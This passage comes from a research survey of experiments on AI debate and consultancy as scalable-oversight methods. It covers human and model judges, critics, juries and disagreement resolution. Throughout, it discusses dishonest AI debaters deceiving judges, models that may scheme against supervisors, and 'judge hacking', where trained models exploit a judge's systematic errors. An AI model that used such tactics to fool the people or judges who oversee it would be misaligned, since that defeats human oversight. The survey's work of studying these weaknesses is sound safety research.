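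A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate therefore recovered about 60% of the accuracy that a model judge lost by not seeing the story.

In half of the human tests, judges could question the experts during the session, and in the other half they read a finished transcript. Debate beat consultancy both with questions (p = 0.048) and without (p = 0.001), and questioning the debaters did not improve accuracy. In the debates that judges only read, their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Combining several people's judgments on the same debate raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

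The errors resembled those in the earlier study. In 74% of failed consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and in 67% of failed debates, the honest debater chose its quotations badly. Judges facing human experts and judges facing models therefore had the same main difficulty with consultancy.

### Does persuasiveness help the truth?

Khan and colleagues ranked 20 versions of their debaters in a tournament, using the Elo system from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the system predicts that the first will win a share

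1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

of their debates. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 samples had a rating of 141 on a scale where Claude 2.1 with one sample was zero, so it should win about 69% of debates between them. Each pair debated every question twice, exchanging sides, so that neither gained from having the easier answer.

Most debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher persuasiveness ratings. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were also more accurate if the model had a high rating. With consultants, however, greater persuasiveness helped the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, and judges became less accurate.

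This result supports the claim that telling the truth is an advantage in debate, but it does not isolate the effect of persuasiveness. The choice of underlying model affected ratings more than the sampling did, and a better model may help the honest side simply by finding better evidence. Stronger debaters did use more verified quotations. Selecting among 16 samples searches for winning tactics much less thoroughly than training does, so the result may not hold for models trained to win debates.

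Some of the honest side's advantage may come from how developers train models. Khan and colleagues found that debaters sometimes conceded when arguing for the wrong answer. If the dishonest side always conceded, judges would be right every time, but researchers would learn nothing about debates against opponents determined to deceive. Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers and adjusted their prompts to make concessions less common.

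They also tested which parts of a debate helped a model judge. Judges did worst when they saw arguments without quotations, better with both, and best with quotations alone. Free argument gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. These findings agree with the 2022 results, in which quotations helped people but the arguments around them did not. Hidden-story debates may therefore work largely because each side has a reason to quote evidence that the other would omit.

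GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed high in debates of up to six rounds but did not improve after the first two. Weaker model judges became less accurate as debates went on.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

In both the 2023 and 2024 studies, consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Experimenters do this to represent a worst case, in which training has rewarded a model for sounding right and its supervisor cannot tell when it is wrong. It also means the judge starts with a 50% chance of being right, as in debate. But a real model that knows the answer may give it far more than half the time, so this rule can make consultancy look less useful than it would be in practice.

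In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposes letting the model choose which answer to defend, even if it may be scheming against its supervisors. Developers would train it to produce the most convincing answer and justification it can. If a true answer is easier to defend convincingly, the model should choose one without needing an opponent.

The results from Michael and colleagues can show how much the 50% rule matters. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. Since overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, assuming equal numbers of each. If a share *h* of consultants defended the right answer and judges behaved in the same way, their accuracy would be

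60% + 28% × *h*.

| Share of consultants with the right answer | Judges who behave as in the experiment | Judges who always believe the consultant | Human debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 84% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% | 84% |
| 86% | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% | 84% |

Consultancy matches debate when about 86% of consultants have the right answer. This threshold is uncertain because it is based on fewer than 50 sessions of each type. Judges who knew that most consultants were right would probably trust them more, which would raise the figures in the second column.

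Michael and colleagues estimate that an honest expert who had read the story would agree with the answer key about 92.5% of the time. A judge who believed that expert would give better answers than one who judged a debate. Debate works better when supervisors cannot assume the expert is honest, because a judge who believes a consistently dishonest expert will nearly always be wrong.

Roger's proposal depends on judges finding true answers more convincing even when they hear only one side. Khan replied that they often will not. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept either one on its own. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two arguments and can choose only one.

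Comparison does not require the debaters to answer each other, however. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads a case for each answer from consultants who do not see each other's work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study of trained debaters, compares this with debate and ordinary consultancy:

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
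|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by 9.0 points on both easy and hard questions. Its lead over double consultancy was only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Most of debate's apparent benefit therefore came from showing the judge a case for both answers. The debaters' replies to each other may have contributed more on hard questions, but judges in the same study were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, which suggests that a longer exchange was not important.

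### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

All the main results so far come from tests where the debaters have extra information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether they extend to other gaps between judge and debater. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, reduced to two options per question:

- *Tasks with a hidden article.* These were QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about shorter articles (BoolQ), and graduate-level science questions with an article that explains the answer (a version of the GPQA benchmark).
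- *Tasks with nothing hidden.* These covered general exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), formal logic (PrOntoQA), questions designed to test truthfulness (TruthfulQA), and GPQA without the article.
- *A task with images.* The judge and debaters both saw the images that accompanied college-level questions (MMMU).

Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, was the main debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Using language models instead of people in every role allowed the researchers to run about five million model calls, but they did not test how well human judges would do.

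Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. This repeats the main result of the two hidden-story studies and extends it to mathematics, logic and other subjects. Stronger debaters also led to more accurate judgments on a range of tasks, as in Khan and colleagues' study, but the effect was smaller.

Debate compared less favourably with direct answering. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate was better than having the judge answer alone, as in the earlier work, but worse than letting the judge read the article. When nothing was hidden, judges moderately weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore caution that beating consultancy is encouraging but may be an easy test, because the consultant is wrong half the time.

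They also let models choose a side. In *open consultancy*, the consultant defends the answer it prefers. In *open debate*, one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly, and the other defends the alternative. The judge in open consultancy was equally likely to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often than in open consultancy but rejected wrong ones much more often.

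An invented example shows why both effects matter. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices rejected | Judge right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82% |
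| Open debate | 72 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 77% |

Consultancy is more accurate here because the model is usually right. But it is useless as a source of training rewards, because the judge accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Debate rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, so training on those rewards favors right answers. Consultancy is therefore better for a user who wants an answer now, and debate is better for improving the model.

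Kenton and colleagues did not train their consultants, so they did not fully test Roger's idea. In an online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger replied that the main question was whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would argue for what it believed to be true. Answering that would probably require training the models further, as would testing whether debate remains useful once debaters have learned to exploit the judge.

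Khan and colleagues had also found little benefit from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge. On all but one of ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Claude 2, a weaker model, did no better on MMLU after reading debates between copies of GPT-4.

The two groups suggested different reasons for this. Khan and colleagues thought the weaker judge was too poor at weighing arguments, and that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively about very hard science questions. Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned the judges to answer questions rather than assess debates, and proposed training them on debates. Better models could overcome the lack of knowledge, but judges tuned to answer questions might need specific training in judging. In 2026 Elasky and colleagues, among others, returned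 to debates without private evidence, using newer models.

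## Debate when the debaters have no private evidence

When the judge can see everything the debaters can, a debate can improve the verdict only by showing the judge something they overlooked or misunderstood. This is a harder test than the hidden-story experiments and closer to the supervision developers need. For example, a person reviewing a long program written by a model usually has the whole program, but may lack the time or skill to find the mistake in it.

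In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found little benefit from debate in this setting. Experiments with newer models have had mixed results but give some indication of when debate helps.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used two copies of a strong model. One, the *proposer*, writes a solution and defends it. The other, the *critic*, reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and argues for that view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong, so consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in most earlier studies.

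The tasks were 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ benchmark and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, where a model must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can check the solutions to both, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They scored the judges by *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", precision (the share of those verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of such solutions that the judge identifies) combine into

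F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". It penalises a judge who approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because the F1 for "incorrect" is zero. A judge who accepts 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 75% and a macro-F1 of 69%. A large gain in macro-F1 can therefore accompany a small gain in accuracy.

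| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
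| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. The size of the first gain depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. The original prompt encouraged scepticism, which led judges to reject many correct solutions. With a simpler prompt, consultancy scored higher and debate scored about the same, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

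In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about equally often with both. This is useful for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

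To test the first condition, they compared the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. In the three successful pairings the critic did better than this judge, and judges who read its criticism scored within three points of it. In the other two the critic had no useful advantage, as it was slightly worse than the judge for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points better for the smaller Qwen models. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this ability alone was not enough to make a pairing succeed.

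For the second condition, they examined how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking:

| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
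| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less when they had a critic to read.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which the critic helped in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The task was to build a tree of *n* points, branching from one root, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree contains all *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and an easy case, and accepted the program. When a critic said the limit was wrong and gave an input that would fail, the judge derived the limit itself, traced an example with three points and a total of 3 (the minimum is 5), and rejected the program.

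In another case, a program worked for every *n* ≥ 1 but failed at *n* = 0, and the critic correctly objected. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

As in the halving debate about a sum, the critic in the successful case reduces a question about a whole program to a question about one input, which the judge can answer. This works only when a flaw in the work is a reason to reject the answer. In pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps, so exposing a bad step did not show that the answer was wrong.

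Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When judges saw only the solution and the critic's first message, they gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings. A single criticism can therefore replace a full debate when the aim is to label answers, and it takes less computation. Later speeches may still be useful in training, which these experiments did not include. Adding a second consultant, which doubled the computation used for consultancy, did not close the gap to debate on the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues have not yet made that comparison for the puzzles.

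Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions. A measure unrelated to the gains would still rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. Neither condition was met in the same two pairings, so the results cannot show whether either matters on its own.

If a critic is reliable and more accurate than the judge, a developer could use its verdicts directly. A separate judge is most valuable for oversight when the critic may be dishonest, but Elasky and colleagues did not test critics that set out to deceive.

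### Judges with strong beliefs

A judge of a program can test an objection by tracing an example, but a judge of a factual question may have little to rely on except existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant over three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

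The debaters had reference sources that the judges lacked, so this experiment falls between the hidden-story tests and the tests with no private evidence. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

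Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, so debate's lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points). The lead among sceptics is not statistically significant. The text gives p = 0.2 and a figure caption gives p < 0.01, but the number of sessions supports the higher value.

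The consultant defended the wrong answer in about half the sessions. In the detailed results, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. Consultancy would therefore match debate if about 70% of consultants had the right answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, that share would have to be about 86%.

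Debate did better than consultancy mainly because it misled judges less often. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The difference in how often judges corrected a wrong answer was not statistically significant at any level of initial confidence.

Even after a debate, the judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for a judge who always reported 50%.

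### People judging unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no reference sources. Their ten little-known subjects included nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Before seeing any arguments, each participant chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers wrote the specific statements in the debates to fit these beliefs. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded research into supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks that such aircraft never existed will find the false statement easier to believe.

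The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and randomly removed responses from the larger group. The study included 507 people, but only 92 judged the main debates and 80 judged the consultancies.

| Procedure and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
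| **Debate, all** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| **Consultancy, all** | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but only 53 of the 92 final answers were right. The approximate 95% interval is 47% to 68%, so the final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing between the two statements. People who started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right.

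The low starting point also makes the gain look more impressive. If the debates had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. But 19 people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which shows that the debates did more than this. If 23 people had switched regardless of which answer was correct, about 13 or 14 of them would have gone from wrong to right.

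Debate again did better than consultancy by misleading fewer people. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Among those who began with the right answer, 11% gave it up after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. The two groups' final accuracies differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57% to 73% without making people more accurate.

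Carro and colleagues claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. In their test, 89 other people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. For instance, after a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards.

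The result for the new question is not evidence of transfer, because its p-value against chance is 1.0 after correction for the number of tests. The rise from 50.6% could also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Carro and colleagues point out that people did about as well on the new questions as others did on the debated ones. But the interval for the difference between these groups, −15.0 to +13.3 points, is wide enough to include no transfer. A larger experiment could still find transfer.

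### Panels of people

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three human judges who had read the same debate but never met. The highest accuracy among human judges came from weighting each group's votes by confidence, as in ReConcile. This raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, while the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5% (p = 0.028 for both improvements).

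We would expect voting alone to produce much of this advantage over individual judges. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, people were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. But when most members of a group began with the same false belief, the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

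Discussion did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In one experiment, people read a debate, answered, and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models that defended opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

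### Models judging the same debates

Debate did not have a consistent effect on model judges. These are the results for judges with no prompted beliefs:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

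Only the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's six-point fall is just short of significance (p = 0.068), and its accuracy fell by nearly eight points after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debates had little to add and gave the false side a chance to mislead them. Gemma had learned fewer of the facts but may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. The study's claim in its title that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate is too broad for these results, since GPT-5.2 did correct its judgments.

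To create panels in which many judges started out wrong, the researchers prompted some models to hold a false belief, but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may simply have been following the first instruction, so these results are less informative about how models weigh arguments.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss each debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Other researchers found the same conformity in multi-agent debate. Without a requirement to agree, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not help seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels also had prompts describing people of different backgrounds,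 so either the models or the prompts could explain the improvement. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

### Settling the dispute before the judge decides

In these experiments, the judge had to choose a side in an unresolved dispute or decide whether to believe a critic. A weak judge may be unable to do this when both sides argue well. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, therefore have the models try to settle the dispute first. The method borrows from human mediation and brings the consensus-seeking of multi-agent debate into oversight:

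1. Two strong models, called consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree, the discussion begins.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the *crux*, the premise or step of reasoning that causes the disagreement.
3. Each states its confidence, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
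5. A weaker model reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

In the debates used for comparison, the models defended their first answers for five rounds and could not change them.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. On each question, one consultant had started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

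| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline here, scoring about the same as the 50% expected from picking one of the two consultants at random. Trusting the better consultant, shown in the last row of the table, is a harder baseline to beat, as it was in the study by Xiong and colleagues. Disagreement resolution scored 7.9 points below it with the first pair of consultants and 2.7 points above it with the second. However, a user can only trust the better consultant if they know which one it is.

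A further test removed that advantage by using questions on which each consultant was right about half the time. The reported accuracy on these questions averaged about 59% for disagreement resolution and about 42% for debate. The discussions therefore tended to favour the right answer, though not on every benchmark. On the hardest one, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only 34% to 36% of the time.

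Jiang and colleagues argue that their method helps most when the judge is weak. They added GPT-4 as a third judge for the first pair of consultants and ranked the judges on each benchmark by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse than debate with the two stronger judges. They did not make this comparison for the second pair, because the judges' unaided scores were too similar.

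This pattern arises because the judge has very little influence on the result. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed discussions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy approximately as

P(right consensus) + P(no consensus) × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side in an unresolved dispute. Since only about 2% of disputes remained unresolved, a judge that accepts every consensus could add at most two points, however capable it was.

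When the consultants settled on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost never rejected it. As in multi-agent debate, success therefore depends on the consultants reaching the correct answer.

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the consultants' confidence is accurate enough. They measure inaccuracy by β, the Brier score of a consultant's stated confidence. The chance of a correct consensus is at least 1 − 8β, a bound that is uninformative once β reaches 0.125.

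The models tested did not meet this condition. They reported high, medium or low confidence, which the researchers converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.0625 on right answers and 0.5625 on wrong ones. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was almost equally confident whether right or wrong. Constant high confidence would produce nearly the same difference between the two scores, although Jiang and colleagues interpret the lower scores on right answers as better calibration.

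GPT-4o was especially easy to persuade. It switched to the other consultant's answer in 86.4% of its turns, going from a wrong answer to the right one in 50.3% of all turns and from the right answer to a wrong one in 36.1%.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would threaten both debate and disagreement resolution. In a debate, however, the judge would still see an honest opponent's objections, because the opponent keeps objecting until the end. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model that never gives way could persuade an honest but compliant one to drop its objection, and the judge would then receive a wrong answer that both consultants support.

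## Whether debate rewards truth or persuasion

Few of the experiments described so far trained debaters to win, and sceptics of judged debate think such training would change the results. Training debaters to win strengthens whatever convinces the judge, whether that is good evidence or something else.

Buhl and colleagues noted that the danger lies in the judge's systematic mistakes. If a judge tends to believe longer arguments, a debater will get slightly more reward for writing them and will learn to do so. High average accuracy gives little protection because a debater can choose what to argue. For example, a judge might misjudge one claim in ten, while a dishonest debater can build its case on any of 20 false claims. If the mistakes are independent, the judge has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of accepting at least one of them.

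Exposing the false claim, as supporters of debate say the opponent will do, changes the verdict only if the judge recognises a good rebuttal. Irving and colleagues intended that refuting one of an opponent's arguments should be enough to win. But they recognised that if one debater makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, the judge may still believe the first after the opponent shows that the second was misleading. Misleading the judge may also be an easier way for the opponent to win than explaining a subtle error.

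*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used training to exploit language models that judged answers to school mathematics problems. The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions, so fooling a judge may not take elaborate tricks.

### How far rhetoric moves a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an argument's style affects human judges. The debates were based on four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. Each of 369 people who had not read the story read one debate and decided who was guilty. They received a small bonus for a right answer.

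In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four rhetorical techniques and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

The rhetorical rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). This is half the difference between a side's win rate when it had this help and its win rate when its opponent did. For example, the side that spoke first won 67% of the time with the help and 50% against it. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so it is unclear which of them worked.

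Liu and colleagues first showed each debate to six language models, and kept it only if the rewriting moved at least one model's verdict towards the rewritten side and moved none away. The result therefore overstates the effect of average rhetoric. It may still understate the effect of rhetoric learned in training, because training would search for winning arguments much more thoroughly.

Only one side in each debate had the rhetorical help. Two debaters that train against each other might learn the same techniques, and the effects could then cancel out, unless the techniques worked better for false claims than for true ones. This experiment was not designed to test that. The interval also treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although they concern only four stories, so it understates the uncertainty about other cases.

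The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The two groups were about equal in size, so overall accuracy was around 52%, barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the 22-point difference to speaking order. But the same side spoke first in every version of a given story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. Differences between the stories could explain some or all of the gap.

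After giving their verdicts, the participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% of those who had read a rewritten debate correctly identified the rewritten side. Those who identified it had chosen that side less often than those who did not (48% against 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

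Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, but have not tested whether this improves accuracy.

### Supervisors who defer to the model

A judge can also favour one side before the debate starts. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. A supervisor who knows that a model is usually right may expect it to be right again and give its arguments more weight.

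In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in earlier evidence for scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who consulted a language model answered difficult exam questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones tended to end in worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise trust the model.

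A person who answers the questions they know and trusts the model on the rest can score well with no real oversight. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person would score 65% by guessing the rest. Trusting the model instead raises the score to 30 + 0.75 × 70, or 82.5%, but the person catches none of the model's errors on those questions. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the combined score falls to the model's 75%.

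Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. All of them could talk to GPT-3.5, and half also read a short argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time. Each group gave only about 384 answers, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

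In the main experiment, 106 people worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and could check it online, and half of them also received research guidance from the model. The guidance brought no overall benefit. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The experiment had no opposing debater, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the results provide little evidence about debates over several turns. The results do show that time and access to evidence may not be enough to correct a supervisor's mistaken trust in the model.

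### Juries as a remedy

Several judges with different weaknesses may be harder for a debater to fool than a single judge. Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical argument for this from *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win a recursive debate, such as the halving debate about a sum, and suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

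Results of this kind go back to Condorcet, whose theorem of 1785 is the first and simplest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. They describe how the accuracy of a group's decision depends on its size. The invented example of a judge who misjudges one claim in ten shows what a jury could add. This table assumes that the jurors make independent mistakes and decide by majority:

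| Jurors | Chance of misjudging a given claim | Chance of accepting at least one of 20 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.8% |

The last column matters most under training, because a dishonest debater will look for a claim that fools the jury. A jury of three is right about an average claim 97% of the time, but the debater would still find a claim that fools it in 43% of cases.

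The independence condition is difficult to meet because language models share many of their errors, as the studies of model panels found. If all the jurors make the same mistakes, the last column stays at 88% however many jurors there are. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible three-member juries from five small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The paper notes that a panel of models with very different errors might do better, but choosing one would require knowing which questions each model gets wrong.

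Voting helped the human panels Carro and colleagues formed, but nobody had trained the debaters to search for mistakes the jurors shared. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance, whereas Voudouris and colleagues stress the worst claim a debater could reach.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

The 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gave early evidence against the sceptics. The researchers trained a language model by having it debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They measured a debater's skill by how often it beat versions from other stages of training.

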